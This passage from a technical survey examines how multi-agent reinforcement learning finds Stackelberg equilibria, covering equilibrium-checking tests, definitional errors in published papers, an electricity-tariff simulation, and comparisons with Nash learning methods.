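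Averaging over a population doesn't remove the problem of several equilibria. Suppose a large crowd plays the example, and each follower's bonus is 0.5 times the share of the crowd that chooses the same action. Everyone playing R is still an equilibrium when p is at most 0.75, and everyone playing L is one when p is at least 0.25.

A smoothed response can remove it. If the followers use a logit response with sharpness k, the share y that plays R satisfies

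y = 1/(1 + exp(−k(0.5 − 2p + y))).

For k below 4, this equation has exactly one solution for each p. With k = 3, the leader does best at p ≈ 0.29, where 93% of the crowd plays R and the leader gets 2.14. But p is above 0.25 there, so if the crowd best-responded exactly, everyone could play L and the leader would get only 0.29.

### A single loop for leader and population

Zeng, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, give the first algorithm for these games with a proven rate of convergence. Earlier methods trained the followers to convergence before each leader update. The new algorithm, AC-SMFG, draws two samples in every iteration and uses them to update everything a little:

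- The leader changes its strategy to raise its own reward, treating the current mean field as fixed.
- The representative follower improves its strategy, with an entropy bonus that smooths its response.
- The estimated mean field moves slightly towards the state just observed.
- Two critics update their estimates of the players' future rewards.

All the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of iterations. The leader's is the smallest and the critics' the largest, but their ratios stay constant, unlike in the two-step-size method of Fiez and colleagues.

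The leader treats the mean field as fixed, so its update includes only the direct effect of its own change. Zeng and colleagues justify this with an assumption they call gradient alignment, which requires the angle between the direct gradient and the total derivative to always be less than 90 degrees. An earlier method by Cui and co-authors required the stronger assumption that the leader's reward does not depend on the population at all.

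The assumption still excludes many games in which anticipating the followers matters. The exact inequalities imply that the direct gradient is zero exactly where the total derivative is zero. A leader that ignores the followers' reaction can therefore stop at the same points as one that anticipates it. The crowd example violates the assumption. With k = 3 and p = 0.5, the direct effect of raising p is +1, but the total derivative is −11. AC-SMFG's leader would keep raising p and end with a payoff of about 1.02 instead of 2.14.

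If the assumptions hold, the smallest expected squared gradient over t iterations falls as 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, reaching 0.01 takes about 10,000 iterations, compared with 100,000 at the known rate for a similar single-loop method for two-level problems. The leader may end at a local optimum. The proof requires an entropy bonus large enough to give the followers a unique equilibrium, so the algorithm doesn't solve the original game, which has no bonus.

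Zeng and colleagues tested AC-SMFG in three simulated economies, with 30 runs each. In a market-entry game, the leader steered followers between two markets, and it learned faster and reached a higher reward than with any of the three comparison methods. In another game, the leader chose where to open a shop, while followers wanted to be near a popular spot but away from crowds. The leader opened at the popular spot when followers didn't mind crowds, and chose a location uniformly at random when they cared only about avoiding crowds. The leader's reward again converged faster than with the other methods, though the followers' reward converged somewhat more slowly.

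In the third economy, the leader used charges and bonuses to make competing firms hold a target level of stock. AC-SMFG beat the other mean field methods but earned the leader slightly less than ADAGE, which uses neural networks to train a leader and a finite group of followers at the same time. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because they approximated the firms' stock levels with a normal distribution. They also recommend simulating followers individually when there are only a few, because the error of the mean field approximation shrinks only as the population grows.

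## Checking that the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium

A flat training curve shows only that the leader's payoff has stopped changing. The players may have reached a Nash equilibrium or a local optimum, or the follower may not have found its best response yet. In a small game, the experimenter can compare the leader's payoff with the value from an exact solver. In any game, five tests help to tell these cases apart:

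1. Freeze the leader, train a new follower from scratch and measure how much more it earns than the old one.
2. Change the leader's strategy, let the follower respond anew and see whether the leader earns more.
3. Change the leader's strategy while the follower stays frozen. If the leader can't gain, the pair may be only a Nash equilibrium.
4. Move the leader slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent and report its payoff there.
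5. Repeat the training from several starting points and look for cycles.

The table gives the largest possible gain under each of the first three tests for four possible results in the 2×2 game, where p is the probability of U. The third column measures this gain relative to what the leader earns when the follower best-responds to the learned strategy.

| Learned pair | Follower's gain from retraining | Leader's gain if the follower responds | Leader's gain if the follower is frozen |
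|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, L | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| p = 0, R | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| p = 0.5, R | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| p = 0.51, R | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.49 |

A Stackelberg equilibrium needs a zero in both the second and third columns, and only p = 0.5 with R has that.

### Retraining the follower

With the leader's strategy fixed, standard reinforcement learning can be used to search for a better response by the follower. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses this method to measure how much an opponent could gain against a fixed strategy in games too large for exact calculation. The follower used for this check should be trained from scratch because the original one may have stopped exploring.

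Failing to find a better response doesn't prove that the old follower was playing a best response. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) points out that a learned response gives only a lower bound on the possible gain. To tighten the bound, its procedure trains three responses with different methods and starting points, using 50,000 practice runs, and keeps the best. It then averages the payoffs over 1,000 episodes.

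That may be too few episodes near a switching point. At p = 0.51, the follower gets a payoff of 1 in 51% of rounds if it plays L and in 49% if it plays R. With 1,000 rounds of each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.022, which is larger than the difference of 0.02. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 5,000 rounds of each. The experimenter should also record what the leader earns against the new follower. Here the follower gains only 0.02 by switching to L, but the leader's payoff drops from 2.51 to 0.51.

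Strategies that do well in training can still fail this test. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player contest in which a new agent was trained against each frozen strategy. The new agent eventually won more than half its games against the strategies from every method compared, so none of those strategies was close to an equilibrium.

### Changing the leader's strategy

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) defines both Nash and Stackelberg equilibria, and the definitions differ only in the leader's condition. A test of the Stackelberg condition has to let the follower respond to each change in the leader's strategy, because holding the follower's strategy fixed tests the Nash condition instead. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* includes the follower's response in its definition of the leader's regret, which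 is the gap between the learned strategy and the best alternative once the follower has responded to each. Its experiments don't estimate this regret, so the paper calls its result a promising operating point rather than a certified equilibrium.

The experimenter has to test large changes to the leader's strategy as well as small ones. If the pair is (U, L), lowering p from 1 to 0.4 raises the leader's payoff to 2.4, but lowering it only to 0.9 reduces the payoff to 0.9, so testing only small changes would wrongly suggest that U is the best choice. The follower also has to be fully trained against each alternative. If the leader moves from p = 0.49 to 0.6 while the follower still plays R, the leader's payoff rises by 0.11, but it will fall to 0.6 when the follower switches.

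If the leader can gain when the follower responds but not when it is frozen, as at (U, L), the pair is probably a Nash equilibrium that the leader could improve on by committing. The frozen test alone can't show whether a pair is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the leader can't gain against a frozen follower because mutual defection is both the Nash and the Stackelberg outcome. When the leader plays D (p = 0) and the follower plays R, the leader can gain 1 against a frozen follower, but D isn't its best commitment.

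A common measure of convergence adds up what each player could gain by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed. The total is 0 at (U, L) and 0.5 at the best commitment, so an experimenter who saved the strategies with the lowest total would keep the pair that earns the leader 1 and discard the one that earns 2.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a simulated government and population in which exploitability fell throughout training, and treats this as a sign of convergence to an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. That inference holds only if exploitability is calculated with the population responding to each alternative government policy.

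### Near misses, starting points and cycles

An experimenter who reports that the leader gets 2.5 at p = 0.5 should also report that it gets 2.49 at p = 0.49 and 0.51 at p = 0.51. In a larger game, the experimenter may not know where the follower switches actions, but can look at the follower's near-best actions instead. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) scores the leader much as Bai and colleagues do, by its worst payoff over the actions that give the follower less than δ below its best payoff. With δ = 0.1, p = 0.49 scores only 0.49, because L gives the follower just 0.02 less than its best action. The best strategy by this measure is p = 0.45, which scores 2.45.

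Gan and colleagues prove that the best score approaches the Stackelberg value as δ shrinks, provided that, for each follower action, the leader has a strategy that makes it strictly better than the rest. Even approximating the most robust strategy is NP-hard, but scoring a given strategy in a matrix game is easy. It only requires listing the follower's near-best actions and taking the leader's lowest payoff among them.

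The same check matters when the tests run in a simulator. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* proves that if the simulator misjudges the value of every leader strategy by at most δ, the leader's regret in the real environment is at most 2δ higher than in the simulator. But these values depend on the follower's response, so a small error about the follower can make δ large. If the follower's real payoff from L is 0.04 higher than in the simulator, the switching point is 0.48 instead of 0.5, and a leader at p = 0.49 gets 0.49 instead of 2.49.

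Several starting points are necessary because a single run may end at a poor local optimum. When the gradient learner from earlier faces a logit follower with sharpness 10 and starts at p = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, seven of the ten runs end with a payoff of about 2.27, and the other three end at about 1. The experimenter should report all ten results and apply the other tests to the best run.

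A payoff curve can stay flat while the strategies cycle, which is another reason to log the strategies. Suppose the leader in matching pennies shows one side of a coin, the follower picks the opposite side, and the leader then switches to match it. The leader's choice changes every round, but the leader loses each time the follower replies, so its payoff curve is flat.

### Why alternating best responses miss the best commitment

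In that example, each player optimises against the other's latest strategy. This procedure resembles Stackelberg learning because the follower responds fully before the leader moves again. But the leader then treats that response as fixed. Starting from the best commitment in the 2×2 game, it goes as follows:

| Round | Leader's strategy | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff | Leader's best response to the follower |
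|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 0.5 | R, by the tie rule | 2.5 | U, expecting 3 |
| 2 | p = 1 | L | 1 | U, expecting 1 |
| 3 | p = 1 | L | 1 | U, expecting 1 |

The procedure reaches the same result from any starting point, because U is the leader's best response to both L and R. More training for either player does not change it. Whenever the procedure stops, it stops at a Nash equilibrium.

As with the gradient methods, a faster follower helps only if the leader's update includes the follower's reaction. In a two-player example, *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) reaches the Nash equilibrium with one setting of the learning speeds. It reaches the Stackelberg equilibrium when the follower adapts much faster, because the leader then follows the total derivative of its cost. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning*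 (2025) also uses a fast follower, but its leader follows only the direct part of the derivative, which leaves out the follower's reaction. The paper calls optimising against the follower's recent state a common practical approximation.

### A definition that describes a Nash equilibrium

*Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (He, Liu and Chen, 2025) describes a leader that commits to a stationary strategy and anticipates the follower's response. Its formal definition of a stationary Stackelberg equilibrium requires the follower's strategy to maximise the follower's value given the leader's strategy, and the leader's strategy to maximise the leader's value given the follower's strategy. The second condition holds the follower's strategy fixed, so the definition as written describes a Nash equilibrium. In the 2×2 game, (U, L) satisfies this definition, but the best commitment doesn't.

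In the full paper, each player's strategy depends only on its own state. The other player's action appears in the action values the learning algorithm uses, but not in the strategies the definition compares. The definition could mean something different if the follower's strategy depended on the leader's current action. A frozen follower could then use a rule such as "L after U, R after D", and a leader optimising against that rule would choose D and get 2.

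Even with such rules, the definition would allow the follower to play L after both actions. That strategy is a best response to a leader that always plays U, and U is the leader's best response to that strategy. To rule it out, the definition would also have to require the follower to give a best reply to actions the leader never takes.

In a shorter workshop version of the paper, He and colleagues define the leader's strategy as a best response to the follower's best response to that same strategy. Such a strategy is again a fixed point of alternating best responses. Their slides give the correct Stackelberg condition, in which the follower's response changes with the leader's strategy. But the learning procedure on the slides still optimises the leader against the follower's latest strategy, so it doesn't solve the stated problem.

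### What the uniqueness theorem guarantees

The theorem in the full paper by He and colleagues assumes that each player always has a single best response and that this response changes gradually. The leader's best response changes by at most d_L times any change in the follower's strategy, and the follower's changes by at most d_F times any change in the leader's. He and colleagues prove that if d_L · d_F < 1, exactly one pair of strategies satisfies their definition. In each round of alternating best responses, the distance between any two leader strategies falls to at most d_L · d_F times its previous value, so every starting point leads to the same pair.

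The theorem therefore guarantees a unique Nash equilibrium among the strategies it covers, and a way to find it, but not that the leader has found its best commitment. In von Stackelberg's duopoly, both sensitivities are 1/2, so their product is 1/4. If the leader starts at its Stackelberg output of 2,000 units, alternating best responses take it to 1,500, then 1,375, then about 1,344, and finally to the Nash output of about 1,333.

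The 2×2 game meets the theorem's assumptions if the follower uses a logit response, but not if it plays an exact best response, which jumps at p = 0.5. The leader's best response is always U, so d_L and the product are both 0. With sharpness 10, the unique equilibrium gives the leader about 1, but committing to p = 0.318 would earn it 2.27.

The workshop version allows several best responses and claims only that an equilibrium exists. Both versions bound the error when the players use logit responses and round their strategies to a grid. When each player has two actions, both sensitivities are 0.5 and the grid error is 0.01, the leader gets within 0.11 of its equilibrium strategy in four rounds (the largest possible distance is 2). The procedure can therefore converge quickly, but it converges to a Nash equilibrium.

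### The electricity-tariff simulation

He and colleagues apply their method to a utility that sets electricity charges for a simulated network with three nodes. Each node has 3,000 consumers with an income of $15,000. The nodes also have households with solar panels and batteries: 1,000 with an income of $25,000 at the first node, 500 with $45,000 at the second and 300 with $65,000 at the third. At each node, an aggregator decides when the batteries charge and discharge. The utility sets a charge per unit of electricity and a fixed charge that depends on income, and tries to equalise the share of income that households spend on electricity.

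The utility and the aggregators learn with PPO, a standard policy gradient method. The aggregators update every three simulated hours and the utility every three days. Over five runs of 100 days, the utility learned to set higher fixed charges for richer households. The gap in spending between households with and without solar panels fell from about 1% of income to about 0.7%.

Electricity prices also became steadier. Over the last three days, the average change from one price to the next was about 3 units smaller than in a comparison without learning or batteries. Because the comparison lacked both, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning. The aggregators did learn to charge around midday, when solar power was plentiful, and to sell electricity in the evening.

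The simulation shows that the utility can learn a tariff that narrows the gap while the aggregators adapt to it. It is less clear whether the utility learned a Stackelberg commitment. The aggregators observe the utility's prices, so even an aggregator with a frozen policy may react to a new tariff. The utility can learn from that reaction, but it wouldn't show how the aggregators would behave after retraining.

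The uniqueness theorem is also unlikely to cover this simulation. He and colleagues show that adding a smoothing bonus to the rewards keeps both sensitivities finite, but their upper limit on each grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ), which is 10,000 at the simulation's discount factor of 0.9999. These limits can guarantee that the product of the sensitivities is below 1 only if the rewards depend very weakly on the players' actions or the bonus is very strong.

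The five runs are a first test of different starting points. The paper doesn't report how much aggregators would gain by retraining against the final tariff, or how other tariffs would perform once aggregators had retrained against them, so a different tariff might narrow the gap further.

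## How learned Stackelberg outcomes compare with Nash learning

A leader has to wait for its followers, query them or model them, whereas Nash learners can all update at once. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on the game and on which equilibrium the players would have reached without a leader.

### When the leader can't lose

In a finite two-player game, a leader that can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria without commitment, because it can commit to its own strategy from one of those equilibria. Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem also covers correlated equilibria. In a generic game, the leader has only one equilibrium payoff with commitment, so it gets at least as much as in its best equilibrium without commitment.

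In the game of chicken from the first section, a coin toss that tells one player to press on and the other to give way is a correlated equilibrium. It gives the leader (3.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2.5 on average, but the leader can get 3.5 by committing to always press on. This approach works in general because, as with signals in a one-round game, the leader can always commit to the mixture that goes with its favourite recommendation.

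The guarantee covers the best commitment, which a learner may not find. At p = 0.51 in the 2×2 game, the leader gets 0.51, about half its Nash payoff. Partial commitment can also hurt the leader. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies a leader that can commit only to a set of actions, such as a range of output. If the available sets divide the leader's options into separate intervals, its payoff lies between the simultaneous-move and Stackelberg payoffs. With other collections of sets, the payoff can fall below the leader's lowest simultaneous-move payoff.

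With three or more players, von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold. The following game shows how a leader with two followers can lose by committing. Each follower chooses A or B, and everyone gets 0 if they differ. Otherwise the payoffs are:

| | Both followers choose A | Both followers choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | Leader 3, followers 1 each | Leader −10, followers 1 each |
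| Leader plays D | Leader 2, followers 1 each | Leader 0, followers −1 each |

If all three move at once, the only Nash equilibrium is U with both followers at A, which gives the leader 3. The followers can't settle on B, because the leader would switch to D and make B unattractive. A committed leader can't switch, so both followers choosing B is an equilibrium whenever the leader commits to playing U at least half the time. A leader that expects the followers to choose B whenever that is an equilibrium has to play U less than half the time to prevent this, so it gets less than 2.5.

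In a stochastic game, a stationary leader that starts from a known state can still commit to its part of any stationary Nash equilibrium. But players who move simultaneously may also use memory, which can give the leader more than the best stationary commitment does. In the earlier three-state game, the best stationary commitment gives the leader −100. Without commitment, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the leader threatens to play U in state 2 if the follower plays L in state 1. The leader loses nothing by carrying out this threat, so the follower believes it and plays R, and the leader gets 0.

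### Commitment or the choice of equilibrium

A leader can gain either by picking its favourite among several equilibria or by reaching an outcome that isn't an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In the 2×2 game, the whole gain of 1.5 comes from reaching a non-equilibrium outcome, because there is only one Nash equilibrium. When two friends choose between a ball game and a shop, the leader gains only by picking the equilibrium it prefers.

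Letchford and colleagues measured the two parts in 2012 on randomly generated stochastic games. For each game they compared three payoffs for the leader:

- its payoff in a correlated equilibrium chosen by a bargaining rule that favours equal gains for both players;
- its payoff in the correlated equilibrium it likes best;
- its payoff as a Stackelberg leader that can send signals.

The leader gained much more from choosing the equilibrium than from commitment, especially when the players were patient. This is probably because patient players can already sustain many outcomes by threatening future punishment, which leaves less for commitment to add. The benefit of commitment also shrank as the number of actions per player grew.

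These leaders had full memory and could send signals, so the results don't apply directly to stationary leaders. The starting point was also a fair compromise, and Nash learners may reach an outcome that is better or worse for the leader.

Some games also differ greatly from the averages over random games. In one example from Letchford and colleagues, the only equilibrium without commitment pays the leader ε and the follower 1, even if the players can coordinate on recommendations. With commitment, the leader gets 1 − ε and the follower still gets 1. A game with these payoffs could let the follower either stop, for (ε, 1), or hand the move to the leader, who picks (1 − ε, 1) or (1, 0). An uncommitted leader would pick (1, 0), so the follower stops. If the leader commits to (1 − ε, 1), the follower can hand over the move and still get 1, which raises the leader's payoff from ε to 1 − ε.

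### What the follower gets

An outcome is Pareto superior to another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination*, argue that when the players' interests largely agree, Stackelberg outcomes tend to be Pareto superior to the average Nash equilibrium. *Inducing Stackelberg Equilibrium through Spatio-Temporal Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a learning method called STEP, repeats the claim without that condition.

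One of the games that Zhang and co-authors use, Maintain, supports them:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 15 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 30, 0 | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 10 |

The pure-strategy Nash equilibria are (B, Y) and (C, Z). (A, X) is not an equilibrium, because the leader would switch to B. If the leader commits to A, the follower plays X and both players do better than in either of these equilibria.

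But this assumes that the leader commits to a single action. A leader that can mix plays A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. The follower is then indifferent between X and Y, and by the tie rule it plays X. The leader gets 27.5. The follower gets 3.75, which is less than it gets in (B, Y) or (C, Z). The next table makes the same comparison for three other games. The game in the second row is the 2×2 game with the follower's payoff at (U, L) changed from 1 to 100. The game called Mixing comes from the STEP experiments.

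| Game | Nash, single actions | Best single-action commitment | Best mixed commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 game | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| 2×2 game with 100 at (U, L) | 1, 100 | 2, 1 | 2.01, 0.99 |
| Maintain | 10, 5 or 5, 10 | 20, 15 | 27.5, 3.75 |
| Mixing | −5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0.83, 4.17 |

In the second row, the follower loses 99 so that the leader can gain 1, and the players' total falls from 101 to 3. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the follower's loss as large as we like. In the other three games, commitment raises the total.

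Zhang and co-authors also compared the two solutions on random 10×10 games, averaging over 2,000 games for each level of correlation between the players' payoffs. When the correlation was high, both players did better in the Stackelberg equilibrium than in the average Nash equilibrium. At a correlation of 1 the players have identical payoffs, so the leader's favourite outcome is also the follower's. In the 2×2 game the correlation is zero. Highly correlated games also tended to have more Nash equilibria, so much of the benefit may come from avoiding the bad ones, which agrees with the 2012 experiment.

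Followers can also do badly against a leader with memory. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies a leader that commits to an algorithm for T rounds without discounting. The follower is guaranteed only its threat value, the most it can get in a round when the leader plays to minimize its payoff. The leader therefore solves a linear program for the mix of action pairs that maximizes its own average payoff while giving the follower at least its threat value on average. It then announces a fixed sequence of action pairs with roughly these frequencies and threatens to punish any deviation by the follower for the rest of the game.

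In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. A leader that commits to one mixed strategy for every round can get at most 1, because the follower always defects. With memory, in the program's solution, the leader defects while the follower cooperates two thirds of the time, and both cooperate the rest of the time. The leader then averages 13/3 (about 4.33), and the follower averages 1, the same as it would get from mutual defection.

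The order of the rounds matters, since the follower would leave if the good part came first. For 31 rounds, the plan of Collina and co-authors works out as follows:

1. For 20 rounds, the leader defects and the follower cooperates.
2. For 10 rounds, both cooperate.
3. In the last round, the leader cooperates and lets the follower defect.

The follower's total is 35. If it defected in the first round, it would get 1 in that round and every later one, for a total of 31. It would also lose by deviating later, because a better part of the sequence always lies ahead. The leader averages 130/31, or about 4.19.

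In the 2×2 game with 100 at (U, L), this kind of leader can average nearly 2.98 in a long game, while the follower's average stays near 0.99.

A follower can end up worse off than in the Nash equilibrium even when the leader pays it. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) gives an example in which the leader commits to a mixed strategy and promises the follower 1 unit of utility if a certain outcome occurs. The leader's payoff rises from 0 in the Nash equilibrium to 1/3, while the follower's payoff, including the payment, falls from 2 to 2/3.

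### Sharing the lead

If leading is an advantage, the players may want to take turns. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a mediator, a separate learner that picks the leader at each step. The mediator is trained to maximise the payoff of the player who ends up with the least.

They test it on a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower automatically copies the leader. Cooperation gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, and defection gives them 3 and −2. Over an episode of four steps with two players, the totals are:

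| Who leads, and how | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player always leads and defects | 12 | −8 |
| The players alternate and defect | 2 | 2 |
| The players alternate and cooperate | 6 | 6 |

Alternation alone therefore gives both players equal rewards, but far less than they could get. To get them to cooperate, the mediator keeps track of past rewards so it can withhold the lead from a player that has been selfish. In the last step, players have no later turn as leader to lose, so the mediator instead threatens to transfer reward from one player to another.

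In five runs of each game, the mediator came close to the best possible result in the prisoner's dilemma and reached it in a version of chicken, with both two and four players. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi compared it with a fixed leader, alternating leaders, leaders chosen by vote and two simpler mediators. All the baselines have leaders, so the experiment doesn't show how simultaneous learners would have done. The full mediator also has a record of past rewards and the threat of transfers, which the fixed, alternating and elected leaders lack.

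The paper's convergence proof assumes that the players and the mediator know the game and that leading always yields a higher long-run payoff than following. The followers are myopic, and everyone knows how they will respond. The paper leaves open what happens when following is the better role.

### Which solution is easier to find

Whether a Stackelberg or a Nash solution is easier to compute depends on the kind of game. In the table, PPAD-hard means at least as hard as a class of problems that always have a solution but no known polynomial-time method for finding it. The first three rows follow a summary by Collina and colleagues.

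| Two-player game | Nash equilibrium | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| One round | PPAD-hard | Polynomial time |
| T rounds, with memory | PPAD-hard if the error must shrink faster than 1/T | Polynomial time for an error of order T^(−1/4) |
| Infinitely many rounds, with memory | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Stochastic game, stationary strategies | PPAD-hard | NP-hard |

In a single-round game with two players, computing the leader's optimal strategy is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium, because it takes only one linear program per follower action. With three players, however, even approximating the leader's value is NP-hard.

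*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2023) proves that finding even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in stationary strategies is PPAD-hard in stochastic games. This holds with two players who take turns and a fixed discount factor. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so stationary Nash equilibria are at least as hard to find. The paper also gives a decentralised algorithm that learns a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if strategies may change over time and the players share a source of randomness.

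Q-learning has similar convergence problems with Nash and Stackelberg solutions. Hu and Wellman's Nash Q-learning solves the small game in each state for a Nash equilibrium instead of a Stackelberg commitment. According to Zhang and colleagues, one form of its convergence proof requires every small game that comes up in training to have an outcome that is best for all players at once. Their own Stackelberg method relies on the same condition. They call it strong because it may fail from the start of training.

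Without that condition, the Nash updates can cycle too, as in the entry-state game from the section on action values. If value iteration solves each small game for a Nash equilibrium and picks the leader's favourite when there are several, the leader's estimate for the entry state cycles through 3, 1.5 and 1, exactly as in the Stackelberg version. If value iteration instead picks the equilibrium in which the leader punishes and the follower stays, it settles there at once. That outcome is worth 1 to the leader, while the best stationary commitment is worth 2.

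Nash learning has firmer guarantees in two classes of games. In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026), each player learns from its own rewards and the current state, without seeing the others' actions. A fast critic estimates what each action is currently worth, the actor shifts gradually towards the best one, and a slow critic updates the long-run values. The paper proves that the players approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games where any number of players share the same rewards. The remaining error is proportional to how often the players explore.

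A leader also helps least in these classes of games. In a zero-sum game with equal discount factors, the Stackelberg and Nash values are the same. With identical rewards, a leader helps only by steering the players to the best equilibrium, and the convergence theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium they will reach.

Learners can also favour good equilibria without a leader. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) applies learning rules designed for one-shot games to the estimated action values in each state. In log-linear learning, for example, one player at a time revises its choice, picking each action with probability proportional to ε^(−payoff), where a small ε makes mistakes rare. As ε shrinks to zero, players with identical rewards spend nearly all their time at the best joint strategy. Under another rule, players in general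 games spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff, even if it isn't a Nash equilibrium, whereas a Stackelberg leader would choose what is best for itself.

Such rules can be very slow to leave a worse equilibrium. In Penalty, a game with identical payoffs, the three Nash equilibria are worth 10, 8 and 2, and every other outcome is worth 0 or a penalty k as low as −100. With ε = 0.1, log-linear learners in the long run spend 100 times as long at the equilibrium worth 10 as at the one worth 8. But if they start at the one worth 8, they leave it only about once in 100 million revisions, because any change by a single player leads to an outcome worth 0 or less.

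### Trained learners side by side

In 2019, Zhang, Chen and co-authors tested their bi-level actor-critic, Bi-AC, against five methods that train agents without a leader. I-DQN trains each agent separately with a deep Q-network. MADDPG and TD3 use critics that take all the agents' actions as input during training. Hysteretic-DQN and Lenient-DQN give less weight to bad outcomes, so that an agent doesn't abandon a good action because of its partner's mistakes.

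Each method ran 100 times on Escape, a game in which all players receive the same payoff. Its pure-strategy Nash equilibria include one worth 15 and one worth 30. The methods were also tested on Maintain. The last column comes from ten runs of a driving simulation in which one car has to merge into the main lane. The car already in that lane is the leader.

| Method | Escape, each player | Maintain, leader | Maintain, follower | Main-lane car goes first |
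|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-AC | 28.5 | 20 | 15 | 72.2% |
| I-DQN | 20.55 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 58.2% |
| MADDPG | 23.4 | 12 | 4.5 | 37.5% |
| TD3 | 15.3 | 11.5 | 5 | 38.6% |
| Hysteretic-DQN | 13.25 | 9.1 | 5.9 | – |
| Lenient-DQN | 13.4 | 8.8 | 6.2 | – |

Both players gain from Stackelberg learning in the two matrix games, but only the leader gains in the driving task. There, the first car through gets 50, the second gets 10, and both get −10 if they crash. Based on the reported outcome frequencies, the follower averages about 20 with Bi-AC and between 26 and 34 with the other methods. The two cars' combined reward is about 58 with Bi-AC and between 55 and 60 with the others, so Bi-AC mainly shifts reward from the follower to the leader.

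Bi-AC has more information than the methods it is compared with, because its follower takes the leader's action as an input. When the trained agents play, each has a copy of the leader's critic and the follower's actor, so the follower can compute the leader's move without observing it. The other methods' agents act without access to each other's current move. In Maintain, that difference alone could explain the result. An ordinary Q-learning follower that observed the leader's action would learn to answer A with X and B with Y, and an ordinary Q-learning leader would then learn that A yields 20 and B yields 10.

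STEP, from 2023, extends the idea to any number of agents in a fixed order, each of which receives the actions of those before it. The experiments on Penalty and Mixing ran for 100 trials of 10,000 steps. In Penalty, STEP reached the best equilibrium in 93% of trials even with k = −100. MAPPO, a widely used policy gradient method, always ended at the equilibrium worth 2 unless k was 0.

The case k = −25 shows why. Against a partner that still acts at random, the action that could lead to 10 averages (−25 + 0 + 10)/3 = −5. The action that leads to 2 averages 0.67, so a simultaneous learner prefers it. A follower that knows the leader's action can avoid the penalty, so the leader soon learns that aiming for 10 is safe.

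In Mixing, the average payoffs were:

| Method | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| STEP | 0 | 5 |
| MAPPO | −1.29 | 2.72 |
| MADDPG | −7.9 | 3.20 |

The paper prints the payoffs for MAPPO and MADDPG the other way round, which would mean that the leader did worse with STEP. This must be an error, because the payoffs match the paper's reported action frequencies only if the two columns are swapped. The follower chose its third action 38% of the time with MAPPO and 78% with MADDPG, and the leader gets −8 or less whenever the follower chooses that action.

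STEP also did better than its baselines in cooperative robot control and highway merging, with five runs per task. Its lead in merging grew as traffic became denser. But STEP's agents again receive the earlier agents' actions during training and compute them after training, while the baselines' agents don't have this information at either stage. Separating its effect from that of the Stackelberg learning rule would require giving the baselines' agents the same inputs in the same order.
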